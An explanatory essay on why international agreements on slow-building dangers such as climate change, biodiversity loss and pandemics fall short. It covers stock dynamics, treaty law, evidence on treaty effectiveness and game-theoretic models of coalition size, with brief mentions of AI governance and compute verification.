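# International coordination on slow-building catastrophic risks and why stated commitments fall short

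## What makes a danger slow-building, and what a commitment consists of

A slow-building risk grows with accumulated actions, so people have to hold back well before they can see the worst harm. Climate change is the best-known example. The loss of species and the damage to the ozone layer have much the same structure, and arms races have some of it. No government can deal with any of these alone, so states have tried to do it by agreement. In *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance*, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl (2025) put the number of multilateral environmental agreements at over five hundred. When states met in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, about 150 of them signed the new conventions on climate and on biological diversity. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) noted soon afterwards that this was nearly the whole UN membership.

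The environment has nevertheless kept getting worse. In Paris in 2015, states agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). An agreement has several parts, and one can fail while the others work, so this does not mean the whole agreement failed. Telling the parts apart requires defining some terms, starting with the danger itself.

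### Stocks, lags and lasting damage

In slow-building risks, the harm depends on how much of something has accumulated, the effects lag behind their causes, and some effects are irreversible.

The stock needs a little arithmetic. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the economics of climate agreements, describes the build-up of greenhouse gases with a single equation:

G(t) = q × G(t−1) + g₁(t) + g₂(t) + … + gₙ(t)

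G(t) is the stock in year t, q is the fraction of last year's stock that survives, and each g is the amount one of the n states adds during the year. Suppose the stock is 500, it loses 1% a year (so q is 0.99), and ten states add one unit each. In the first year 5 units disappear and 10 arrive, so the stock grows by 5. If the states instead halved their additions, which would be a major diplomatic achievement, 5 units would disappear and 5 would arrive, leaving the stock at 500. If harm depends on the stock, the harm would continue as before.

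| What the ten states do | Added per year | Stock after one year | Level at which the stock finally settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 505 | 1,000 |
| One state stops entirely | 9 | 504 | 900 |
| All halve their additions | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| All stop entirely | 0 | 495 | 0 |

The same effort achieves less after a delay. If the states change nothing for 22 years, the stock reaches about 600. Halving the additions then lowers the stock by one unit in the first year, and the stock takes about 69 years to lose half of what it gained during the delay.

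Carbon dioxide is a harder case than the example. Temperatures peak only around when CO₂ emissions reach net zero, meaning people remove as much of the gas as they add, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Halving emissions would slow the warming but not stop it.

Lag is distinct from accumulation, though the two usually occur together. Sea level keeps rising long after air temperature has stabilized, because the deep ocean and ice sheets respond slowly. The damage visible in a given year is therefore less than the damage that earlier actions have already made unavoidable, so a government that waits for visible damage before acting will start late.

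UNEP's summary lists irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost carbon, ocean circulation and coral, and the risk of each rises with every further fraction of a degree and every further year above 1.5°C. Removing carbon from the air might one day bring the temperature back down, although UNEP considers it uncertain whether this can be done at the necessary scale. Even then, it would not restore what had been lost in the meantime, as one speaker says in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. The three features vary in strength from one danger to another. For example, a nuclear buildup is easier to reverse than an extinction because states can dismantle warheads.

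Advanced AI comes up in the same discussions because its capabilities build up with each generation of systems, and because states would have to agree on restraint before anyone had seen the worst harm. How far AI fits the pattern is debatable. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the conventional picture of a single decisive catastrophe with one in which smaller harms accumulate until they pass a critical threshold.

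### Why nobody can make a state do its share

Protection from a danger of this kind is a global public good: nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. In the example above, a state that gives up its additions entirely bears the whole burden and cuts the stock's yearly growth from 5 to 4. All ten states benefit equally from that small improvement, including the nine that did nothing. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden, and a state can do it without ill will.

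The resulting shortfall can be very large. FAO works through a case of ten identical states that share a pollution problem. Acting alone, each state cuts its pollution by 40 units. If the ten chose their cuts to maximise their joint benefit, each would cut by 400. The difference is tenfold because a state acting alone counts only its own tenth of the benefit. Real states are not identical, and for some dangers the main difficulty is that costs and benefits are unevenly distributed. The costs of conserving species, for example, fall mostly on countries with tropical rainforest, while much of the benefit goes to rich countries elsewhere.

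States have more reason to pollute when pollution accumulates. In a one-off game, a state pollutes too much because it ignores the harm to others. In Harstad's model, where the stock of pollution carries over from year to year, a state also has a reason to pollute because a larger stock will push other states to cut back more later. It has a reason to put off investing in clean technology too, since other states will then expect it to emit more and will do more themselves. The model treats each country as a single far-sighted decision-maker, so it is not a reliable description of how actual governments decide. But it suggests that the lack of an agreement does more harm when a danger builds slowly than a one-off model would predict.

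Within a country, the government can tax or fine free-riders, and two firms that distrust each other can sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it. States have no equivalent enforcer. One state can take another to the International Court of Justice, but as FAO observes, nobody can force the accused state to defend itself there or to accept the punishment if it loses. An agreement between states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

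States face penalties for breaking a commitment only if they first agree to them, but they sometimes do agree. Trade agreements under the World Trade Organization carry real consequences for breaches, and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl infer that the states involved cared more about high compliance than about their sovereignty.

### Four kinds of promise

News reports use "commitment" for promises of very different legal weight. Treaties carry the most weight. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title, so a protocol or a charter can be a treaty. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. A treaty creates no duties for a state outside it without that state's consent.

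A political declaration often comes out of the same conferences as a treaty and reads much like one, but the governments that issue it take on no legal duty. Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that parties to human rights declarations often choose the term deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations. Declarations can still become binding later, as the provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did as customary law, the body of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law.

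A voluntary pledge is a target that a state sets for itself, and it can be part of a treaty. The Paris Agreement, for example, is a treaty that obliges each party to submit a climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution, but each party decides how much its plan promises. Under this design, called pledge and review, states also report on their own targets, and the parties periodically review the results together. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl find the same split across the big environmental conventions. The legally binding duties mostly concern procedure, such as drawing up plans and reporting on them, while many of the others are so vague or so hedged with conditions that people call them "moral obligations". A reader may therefore know that a climate agreement is legally binding and still know very little about emissions.

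A company's commitment is even further from a treaty. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, so a company cannot become a party to a treaty in this sense. This matters a great deal for AI because many of the promises come from frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI systems of their time. A company can usually revise such a promise when circumstances change, unless a government writes it into law or the company puts it in an enforceable contract.

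### Getting in and getting out

A state takes on a treaty's duties in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording, and representatives then sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for that, but major treaties generally also require ratification, the formal act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound. In many countries the government must first get its legislature's approval, and some signatories never do. Between signing and ratifying, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Even that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

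The next step is entry into force, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, describes as the moment a treaty becomes legally binding. This typically requires a fixed number of ratifications, which can take a long time. The Vienna Convention opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. In ten years, the stock in the worked example would have grown from 500 to about 548, even if every delegation had acted in good faith.

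A state can also join a treaty without accepting every clause. It does this by attaching a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. Reservations are allowed unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. The rule on amendments is a bigger problem for a danger that unfolds over decades because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If some members learn that the original target was too weak, they can tighten it for themselves but have to persuade the others to do the same.

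A government that no longer wants to be bound by a treaty can lawfully withdraw instead of breaching it, if it follows the treaty's exit clause or the general rules of the Vienna Convention. It normally has to leave the whole treaty rather than drop individual duties, and it keeps any obligations it has under international law independently of the treaty. The United States has formally withdrawn from the Paris Agreement for the second time, and UNEP gave that withdrawal as one reason why its 2026 outlook was worse than the previous year's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

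### Five parts and three gaps

A working commitment has five parts, whatever its legal form. States join it, set a target, and keep to that target over time. Someone checks whether they do, and the other parties respond to breaches.

Harstad gives two reasons for separating a state's decision to join an agreement from its decision to comply. A state joins once, at the start, but decides every day whether to comply. A state that cheats can also expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. The longer the time between a breach and its discovery, called the detection lag, the more a state can gain by cheating. Getting states to comply may therefore be harder than getting them to join.

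Checking compliance involves monitoring and verification. Monitoring means collecting information on what the parties do. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party complies, in a way that other parties can trust. A state's report on its own emissions provides monitoring but, without some outside scrutiny, little verification. Both are easier when there is something to count, such as tonnes of gas or missile launchers. For AI, people usually propose counting compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI systems, in chips or in operations (FLOP).

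Environmental treaties tend to be weakest, by design, in how they respond to breaches. Enforcement means consequences that leave a state worse off for breaching a treaty or staying outside it. The Paris Agreement describes its compliance committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the global biodiversity framework that states adopted in 2022 has similar language. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl read such clauses as a sign that states are generally unwilling even to stigmatise one another for violations, let alone impose sanctions.

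States can fall short of a collective goal in three ways. The participation gap is the shortfall caused by states that stay out of an agreement or leave it. The ambition gap is the difference between what all pledges together would achieve and what the agreed goal requires. For instance, full delivery of the latest climate pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, but UNEP's most demanding remaining pathway requires a 45% cut. The implementation gap is the difference between what states pledged and what their policies will deliver.

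The three are best examined together, because a shortfall can move from one to another. The gap between climate pledges and actual policies appeared to shrink in UNEP's 2026 figures. The Mail & Guardian explains that this was largely because UNEP, after the American withdrawal, had replaced the country's pledge with a projection based on its current policies. This change turned an implementation gap into a participation gap without lowering emissions.

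None of these gaps is the same as a breach of law. Compliance is doing what an agreement requires, whether or not that solves the problem. Effectiveness is the change an agreement causes compared with what would have happened without it. A state that promises only what it was going to do anyway will comply fully, but the agreement will not change what it does. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl note that countries with enough administrative capacity can be quite diligent about submitting plans and reports under treaties that have little influence on their behaviour. FAO had the same worry about the Rio conventions soon after they were signed. With almost every country taking part, the texts might merely have codified what each would have done alone.

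## How often international agreements achieve their aims

FAO's worry that the Rio conventions might change nothing applies to any treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tested it quantitatively across international law. The study found that treaties on trade and finance mostly did what states intended, but it found no reliable evidence that other treaties did.

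### What the pooled studies found

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records for studies that measured the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. They found 224. Only 82 of these, which the team treats as the higher-quality ones, gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier says the team analysed 53 treaties.

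The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). Researchers conventionally treat a value above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. The treaty counts in the table come from Down To Earth's news report on the study, *More harm than good*.

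| Policy area | Treaties evaluated | Of these, with enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect |

The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty analysed in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. Studies linked the convention to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

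Hoffman and colleagues also compared four optional design features of treaties. Transparency provisions require the parties to share information, and oversight provisions let someone monitor the parties. Complaint procedures let an aggrieved party bring a case. Enforcement provisions set sanctions for breaches, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a future treaty in these areas without enforcement is unlikely to be worth the considerable effort of making it, and could do harm.

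Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, perhaps because a large group working by consensus has to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues infer that treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure surrounding the negotiations, and much less through the law that follows.

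### How much rests on a few treaties

The evidence on enforcement is weaker than the advice based on it suggests. If Down To Earth's counts are right, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement provisions, and both were environmental. Those two could differ from the other 31 in many ways besides their sanctions, and no statistical method can reliably separate the effects of these differences with so few cases. The trade and finance treaties allow a much more balanced comparison, since nine had enforcement provisions and eleven did not. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement made no difference among these treaties.

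The team planned this comparison in advance. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists both policy area and enforcement among the planned subgroup analyses. This makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking result, but the comparison is still limited by the small number of treaties.

Trade agreements may work without formal sanctions because members can take back what they gave. If one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs against that country alone. Members of a climate treaty cannot respond this way, because they cannot withhold a stable climate from a single polluter. If this explanation is right, the success of trade treaties is weak evidence of what a climate treaty without sanctions could achieve.

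The evidence on environmental treaties is similarly limited because the meta-analysis covers only five, while Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, cites estimates of around 3,600 international environmental agreements. Those five may also not be typical, since they are agreements that someone had chosen to evaluate quantitatively.

The Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. Suppose one treaty cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Its Z-statistic is 4. Another cut pollution by 30%, but with a standard error of 20 points, so its Z-statistic is only 1.5 and the effect is not counted as significant. The second treaty may well have done far more good. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is a fair reading of the evidence, but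 the title of their brief goes further.

In the study, the effect of forum size is hard to separate from the effect of subject matter. Economic bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, negotiate economic treaties, while the United Nations handles most of the human rights and environmental ones. Small forums may therefore look effective because of the subjects they handle. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was among the study's best performers, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), has more than 160 members.

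The finding on timing is also hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement. If a treaty has no further effect once it becomes law, legal sanctions seem unlikely to be what makes it work. States might adjust early because they expect sanctions later. They might also sign when their policies are already changing, in which case the treaty did not cause the change attributed to it.

### Full compliance with no effect

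Scholars were arguing about what the compliance record shows long before anyone pooled these studies. Chayes and Chayes (1993) hold in *On Compliance* that most states comply with most of their treaty obligations most of the time. In their view, states seldom cheat deliberately. A treaty may be vague enough for honest disagreement, or a government may lack the money, staff or control over its own industries to do what it promised. Some required changes also take years, so a state can be in breach while still working towards compliance.

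It follows that the other parties should try to help a state in breach before punishing it. They can clarify the rules, pay for administration, and accept a level of overall compliance that is good enough for the treaty's purpose. This became known as the managerial approach. Its proponents described the effort to write sanctions into treaties as "largely a waste of time".

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accept that compliance is high in general and that states have achieved it with little enforcement. They reject the inference that enforcement is unnecessary, because states often write treaties that are easy to obey, requiring little more than they would have done without one. They define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

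Suppose three states each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Newer technology is already replacing their old factories, so without a treaty they would emit 80, 85 and 90 units ten years from now. The table compares this outcome with two possible treaties.

| | State A | State B | State C | States complying | Pollution avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 80 | 85 | 90 | – | – |
| Treaty with a cap of 90 each | 80 | 85 | 90 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
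| Treaty with a cap of 50 each | 50 | 65 | 75 | 1 of 3 | 65 |

Under the cap of 90, every state complies, but the treaty doesn't change their emissions. It might still look like a success because total emissions have fallen from 300 to 255, though they would have fallen that far without it. Under the cap of 50, two of the three states are in breach, but the treaty has prevented 65 units of pollution. Someone who judged the two treaties by their compliance rates would therefore choose the less effective treaty.

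The example shows that we cannot infer from high compliance whether real treaties are shallow, but it does not show that they are. The real disagreement between the two camps is about what would happen if states agreed to something demanding. Downs and colleagues expect deeper treaties to create more temptation to cheat, and so to need stronger enforcement. The Chayeses would expect the two states that breached the cap of 50 to need more time or help.

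Hoffman and colleagues' results slightly favour Downs and colleagues' view. Transparency, oversight and complaint procedures are all tools of the managerial approach, and none was associated with better results outside trade and finance. But the four features that the team compared did not include money or technical help, the natural remedies for weak capacity. Laurens notes that many developing countries cannot afford to carry out their treaty obligations. For them, the Chayeses' diagnosis is at least partly right, and a fine would make things worse.

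### Which states join

A treaty's effect is also hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Add to the example a fourth state, which would emit 100 units with or without a treaty and therefore declines to join the one with a cap of 90. After ten years the members emit 85 units on average and the outsider emits 100. A researcher who compares them will credit the treaty with a cut of 15 units per member, when its true effect is zero. This is a selection effect, in which differences between the states that join and those that stay out explain some or all of the result.

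Researchers can correct for this statistically, but only for differences they know about and can measure. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested the usual methods. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of things that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added one variable, membership of the WTO or GATT. This variable served as a placebo, so a sound method should show that it has no effect, except for the occasional fluke.

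Chaudoin and colleagues found an effect of membership in about a third of the 94 analyses, whereas chance alone would produce nine or ten significant results at the threshold they used. They repeated the exercise with the treaty on trade in endangered species and again found far too many effects, including an apparent 8.1% cut in infant mortality from joining. The common corrections did not solve the problem, and some created new false results.

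Selection usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is, because the states most likely to comply are also the most likely to join. It therefore does little to explain the weak results that Hoffman and colleagues found for environmental and security treaties, but it casts more doubt on the success they found for trade treaties. Poirier and Hoffman report that GATT had two of the largest intended effects on social and civil liberties, one of them a fall in child labour. This closely resembles the kind of result that Chaudoin and colleagues produced with a placebo.

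Human rights treaties may be the exception, because if repressive governments sign them for show, selection makes the treaties look less effective than they are. Evidence on the Convention Against Torture is mixed. Down To Earth describes one study in which signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another in which joining made torture more likely. The effect of the Convention on the Rights of the Child is also hard to measure, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it and there are almost no non-members to compare with.

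A treaty that attracts willing states can still be useful. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) make this point in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein. She had argued that the countries accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were largely those that were going to follow it anyway. Simmons and Hopkins agree that selection is a real problem, but argue that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. A government may join because it means to comply, and its successor may then find the policy harder to reverse. For a danger that builds over decades, the constraint could matter more than the screening.

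Researchers can sometimes compare a treaty's members with their own past. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* evaluates the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty by projecting earlier cigarette consumption forward and comparing the projection with actual consumption. The paper notes that the policies the treaty recommends can work well even if the treaty is not the reason governments adopted them. The method needs good records from before the treaty, which Laurens notes are scarce for many environmental agreements.

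All these studies also leave out negotiations that never produced a treaty. On 15 August 2025, a fifth round of talks on plastic pollution ended in Geneva without an agreed draft. Kim and Bridgewater (2025), in *Environmental treaties are paralysed*, blame consensus decision-making, which lets the most reluctant governments set the level of ambition. When talks do succeed under this rule, states often agree on a text by postponing the issues they could not settle.

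### Biodiversity targets and the pandemic agreement

In 2002 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to slow the loss of biodiversity significantly by 2010, but they missed that target. In 2010 they adopted the Aichi targets for 2020 and missed those too. In 2022 they replaced them with the Kunming-Montreal framework, whose targets for 2030 include protecting 30% of the world's land and sea. The global targets are collective, and each government decides in a national plan what it will contribute. Laurens sees an advantage in this flexibility, because countries can raise their ambition as knowledge improves. However, countries can also aim low without penalty under the framework.

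The new framework mostly adds measurement, through a common set of indicators and a timetable for collective reviews. The first review is due at the parties' conference in October 2026. A review can show that the national plans do not add up to the global targets, but governments still have to act on the result. Kim and Bridgewater are sceptical that they will. They point to the first Global Stocktake under the Paris Agreement, which showed that the world was not on track to meet the agreement's goals and led to little action.

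Governments may meet a target in full without solving the underlying problem. They can promise and report on the area they protect because they can measure it, but Kim and Bridgewater argue that larger protected areas offer little defence against extinctions caused by climate change. Similarly, the World Heritage Convention's list of protected places includes 29 coral reefs, but the convention gives nobody the authority to deal with the warming and acidification that threaten them, so a government could look after its reef exactly as the convention requires and still lose it.

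Money is another weak point. In February 2025, parties to the biodiversity convention launched the Cali Fund to share the gains from using genetic resources. By October, Kim and Bridgewater wrote that it was struggling to reach its targets. A similar bargain has been the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025. Countries where a dangerous new pathogen appears are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly, and in return they want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and drugs that others develop from that material.

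States could not agree on the terms of this exchange, so they adopted the main text and left the exchange to an annex. They also decided that the agreement would not open for signature until they had adopted the annex. Adopting the main text in May 2025 therefore settled most of the wording but bound nobody. This order suited governments that wanted a visible success after years of talks, but it postponed the central exchange to a time when memories of Covid-19 would be weaker.

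The arrangements for checking pandemic preparedness are no stronger than those for biodiversity. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes the existing tools as mostly voluntary or based on self-reporting. Each state assesses itself once a year under the older International Health Regulations, and critics regularly question these reports because governments can easily manipulate them. The WHO introduced outside evaluations as a remedy, but they are voluntary and their use remains limited. In earlier emergencies, some governments refused to share data or vaccines, which a good self-assessment score could not have prevented.

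## Why so few states join demanding agreements

Treaties that nearly every state joins often require little of their members. Economists explain this with a model in which each state decides for itself whether to join an agreement that demands real restraint. In the simplest version, at most three states join, no matter how many states exist or how serious the danger is.

### The limit of three

Suppose n identical states share a danger, and each chooses an amount of restraint, x. Restraint costs a state (b/2)x², so each further unit costs more than the last. Every state gains c from each unit of restraint, whichever state provides it. A state's payoff is therefore:

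payoff = c × (total restraint of all n states) − (b/2)x²

A state acting alone adds restraint until the cost of the next unit equals the benefit to itself. When it has adopted x units, the next one costs bx and brings it a benefit of c, so it stops at x = c/b. The members of a coalition of m states choose together and count the benefit to all m of them, so each chooses mc/b. States outside the coalition still choose c/b.

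Now suppose one member considers leaving, and expects the other m − 1 to stay together and adjust to their smaller number. Total restraint would fall by 2(m − 1)c/b, which would cost the leaver 2(m − 1)c²/b. But its own restraint would fall from mc/b to c/b, which would save it (m² − 1)c²/2b. Staying pays only if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to:

m² − 4m + 3 ≤ 0, or (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0

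This holds only when m, the number of members, is between 1 and 3. The loss from leaving grows in proportion to the size of the coalition, while the saving grows with its square, so in a coalition of four or more, any member would do better by leaving. With three members, a state is indifferent between joining and staying out, and modelers usually assume it joins.

The table shows this calculation for ten states, with b and c both equal to 1. FAO used the same case for pollution, but its payoffs are divided by 400 here.

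| Members | Restraint per member | Payoff inside | Payoff outside | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| 8 | 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A state considering becoming the fourth member would get a payoff of 14 by joining, less than the 15.5 it already gets outside, so it stays out. If all ten states were members, any one of them could raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5 by leaving. The three-state agreement raises the total payoff from 95 to 143, a gain of 48, or about 12% of the possible gain of 405.

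The condition does not depend on b or c. Harstad points out that a more serious danger makes joining more valuable but also more burdensome, because the coalition will then demand more, and the two effects cancel. The number of states does matter. With n states, three members capture 12(n − 2)/[n(n − 1)²] of the possible gain, according to Karp and Simon (2012) in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*. That is 45% with five states, 12% with ten, 3% with twenty and about 0.1% with a hundred.

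According to Karp and Simon, laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation. But real treaties often have far more than three members, a mismatch economists call the "paradox of international agreements". Either the large treaties are not demanding, or the model leaves out something that sustains demanding ones.

### When nearly everyone joins

The economist Scott Barrett, who also wrote the FAO study, argued mainly for the first explanation. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would without one. In one version of his model, where each extra unit of restraint brings less benefit than the last, a stable coalition can include every state, but with many states this happens only if full cooperation would be barely better than acting alone.

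Few states join demanding agreements because the other members will respond to a state that leaves only in ways that serve their own interests at that point. In a large group, one departure hardly changes what is best for the rest, so their response is mild.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) developed this into a general account of when broad cooperation can last. Suppose there are 200 states, and each one that exercises restraint gives every state a benefit of 1 but lowers its own payoff by 199.5. If all 200 exercise restraint, each gains 0.5 overall. If one state then left, the other 199 would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop. No state leaves, because every state knows the others would respond this way.

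Now suppose the cost falls to 49.5. Each state would gain 150.5 from full cooperation. But if one state left, the others would still gain 149.5 each by carrying on, so they could not credibly threaten to stop, and the leaver would gain 199 without bearing any of the cost. Members would keep leaving until 50 remained. If one more left, the rest would lose by carrying on and would stop, so the 50 stay. Each member gains 0.5, while each of the 150 outsiders gains 50.

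All 200 states therefore cooperate when full cooperation is worth 100 in total, but only a quarter of them do when it would be worth 30,100. The smaller coalition still achieves more, with a total gain of 7,525. Barrett's result is about how much of the possible gain states give up, and a treaty with few members may still be more useful than one with many.

His argument also bears on the dispute between the Chayeses and Downs and his colleagues about why states comply. Barrett assumes, in the Chayeses' favour, that every state obeys the treaties it joins. Broad, deep cooperation still fails, because no norm of international law obliges a state to join in the first place. (Cheating after joining is a further problem.)

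The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, challenges this pessimism because nearly every country has joined it and carried it out. Barrett attributes its success to members restricting trade with non-members, which makes staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no such provision. He also warned that skilled negotiators could not repeat Montreal's success by skill alone, because the underlying costs and benefits have to make the threat to restrict trade credible.

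### When the cost of restraint levels off

Karp and Simon questioned whether the theory justified so much pessimism. They confirmed that no more than three states join if the cost of each further unit of restraint rises at a steady or increasing rate. Earlier work had always assumed that costs rise this way, but standard economic theory does not require it.

Costs can level off when a country has more than one technology available. In one example, countries generate electricity from coal and can switch to gas, which cuts some emissions, or to solar, which cuts all of them. A small coalition would find only gas worthwhile. Once enough states had joined, all the members would switch to solar. If one state then left, the rest might go back to gas, and the state that left would lose much more than in the basic model.

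The ten-state example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the first nine units of restraint cost the same as before, but a new technology makes the cost of each further unit rise only 1/64 as fast. Ten members would provide 73 units each, while nine members would provide only 9 each. A state would earn 81.5 whether it stayed or left, so all ten would stay. This is the smallest improvement of its kind that meets Karp and Simon's condition for full participation.

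However, the example works only if costs level off at just the right point, and Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large coalitions may depend sensitively on the exact numbers. The three-state agreement also remains stable, so states might not reach the larger one. The larger agreement also requires the nine remaining members to be willing to abandon most of their restraint when the tenth leaves, but if they had already built the solar plants, they would probably keep running them. The argument still shows that the limit of three is not a general law, and that cheaper technology can increase membership as well as reduce it.

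### What a state expects if it leaves

The basic model assumes that a state considering whether to leave expects everyone else to stay. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) contrast this with two other assumptions in the literature. One is that a single departure destroys the whole agreement. The other is that states are farsighted, meaning they work out who else would leave after them.

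Suppose states can leave but not return, and five of the ten are members, each earning 17.5. If one left, another would follow, because a coalition of four is not stable, and membership would fall to three. The first state to leave would then earn 15.5 instead of 17.5, so all five stay. A coalition of six is not stable, because a state can leave and rely on the other five to stay. By the same reasoning, seven is unstable and eight is stable.

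| What a leaver expects | Largest stable coalition of the ten | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| The others stay and adjust | 3 | 12% |
| Others leave until the rest are stable | 8 | 76% |
| The agreement collapses | 10 | 100% |

The costs and benefits are the same in all three rows, so the prediction depends heavily on what governments believe would happen after an exit, and those beliefs are hard to observe. Expecting total collapse seems too pessimistic, at least for climate agreements. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and neither treaty ended as a result.

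The length of an agreement can also change what a state loses by staying out. Harstad describes a model, developed with Marco Battaglini, in which states agree on emission caps but leave investment in clean technology to each government. A short agreement discourages investment because a state that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter cap in the next round. A long agreement mostly avoids this problem.

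If a state stays out when the others expected it to join, they may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join next time. Investment falls in the meantime, which hurts the outsider along with everyone else. The threat of a short agreement makes free-riding less attractive, so more states join. In equilibrium they all join at the start and sign a long agreement instead.

The maximum coalition size in Harstad's model varies widely with the assumptions. If states value the next period's payoff at 90% of this one's, up to 21 can form a coalition when the marginal cost of clean technology rises as fast as that of using less energy. If the marginal cost of clean technology rises twice as fast, the limit is four. The threat also fails in very large coalitions, because one missing state matters too little for the others to wait for it. In later work that Harstad cites, investments are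 timed differently, so short agreements do no harm and the coalition is small again.

### Unequal states and side payments

When states are identical, members cannot hold a larger coalition together by paying one another. With ten states, a coalition of four would earn 56 in total. Each member could get 15.5 by leaving if the other three stayed, so keeping all four would take at least 62. However they divided the 56, at least one member would gain by leaving.

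Payments can work if some states care much more than others. Suppose one of the ten states gains 7.75 from each unit of restraint and the other nine gain 0.25 each, so the world still gains 10. Under full cooperation, each of the nine would lose 25 and would need about 47 in compensation to do as well as it would by leaving. The first state would pay out about 423 and keep about 302, compared with only 187 if it left. All ten would therefore stay and capture the full possible gain.

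This example requires an extreme difference between states. If the large state gained 5.5 per unit and the others 0.5 each, no set of payments would keep all ten in the agreement. The example fits Barrett's finding, as reported by Harstad, that side payments may be necessary for a large coalition when countries are very unequal. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, a 2010 paper that applies the theory to debris in orbit, builds on findings that differences in costs and benefits can allow larger and more useful coalitions.

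Without payments for joining, inequality between countries often makes cooperation harder. Grabisch and colleagues cite a study in which large coalitions formed only if they included countries that benefited greatly from polluting and suffered little from the damage. Such countries cut their emissions little, so the additional members hardly lowered total emissions. Payments can also discourage states from joining, since a state that expects to be paid has a reason to hold out.

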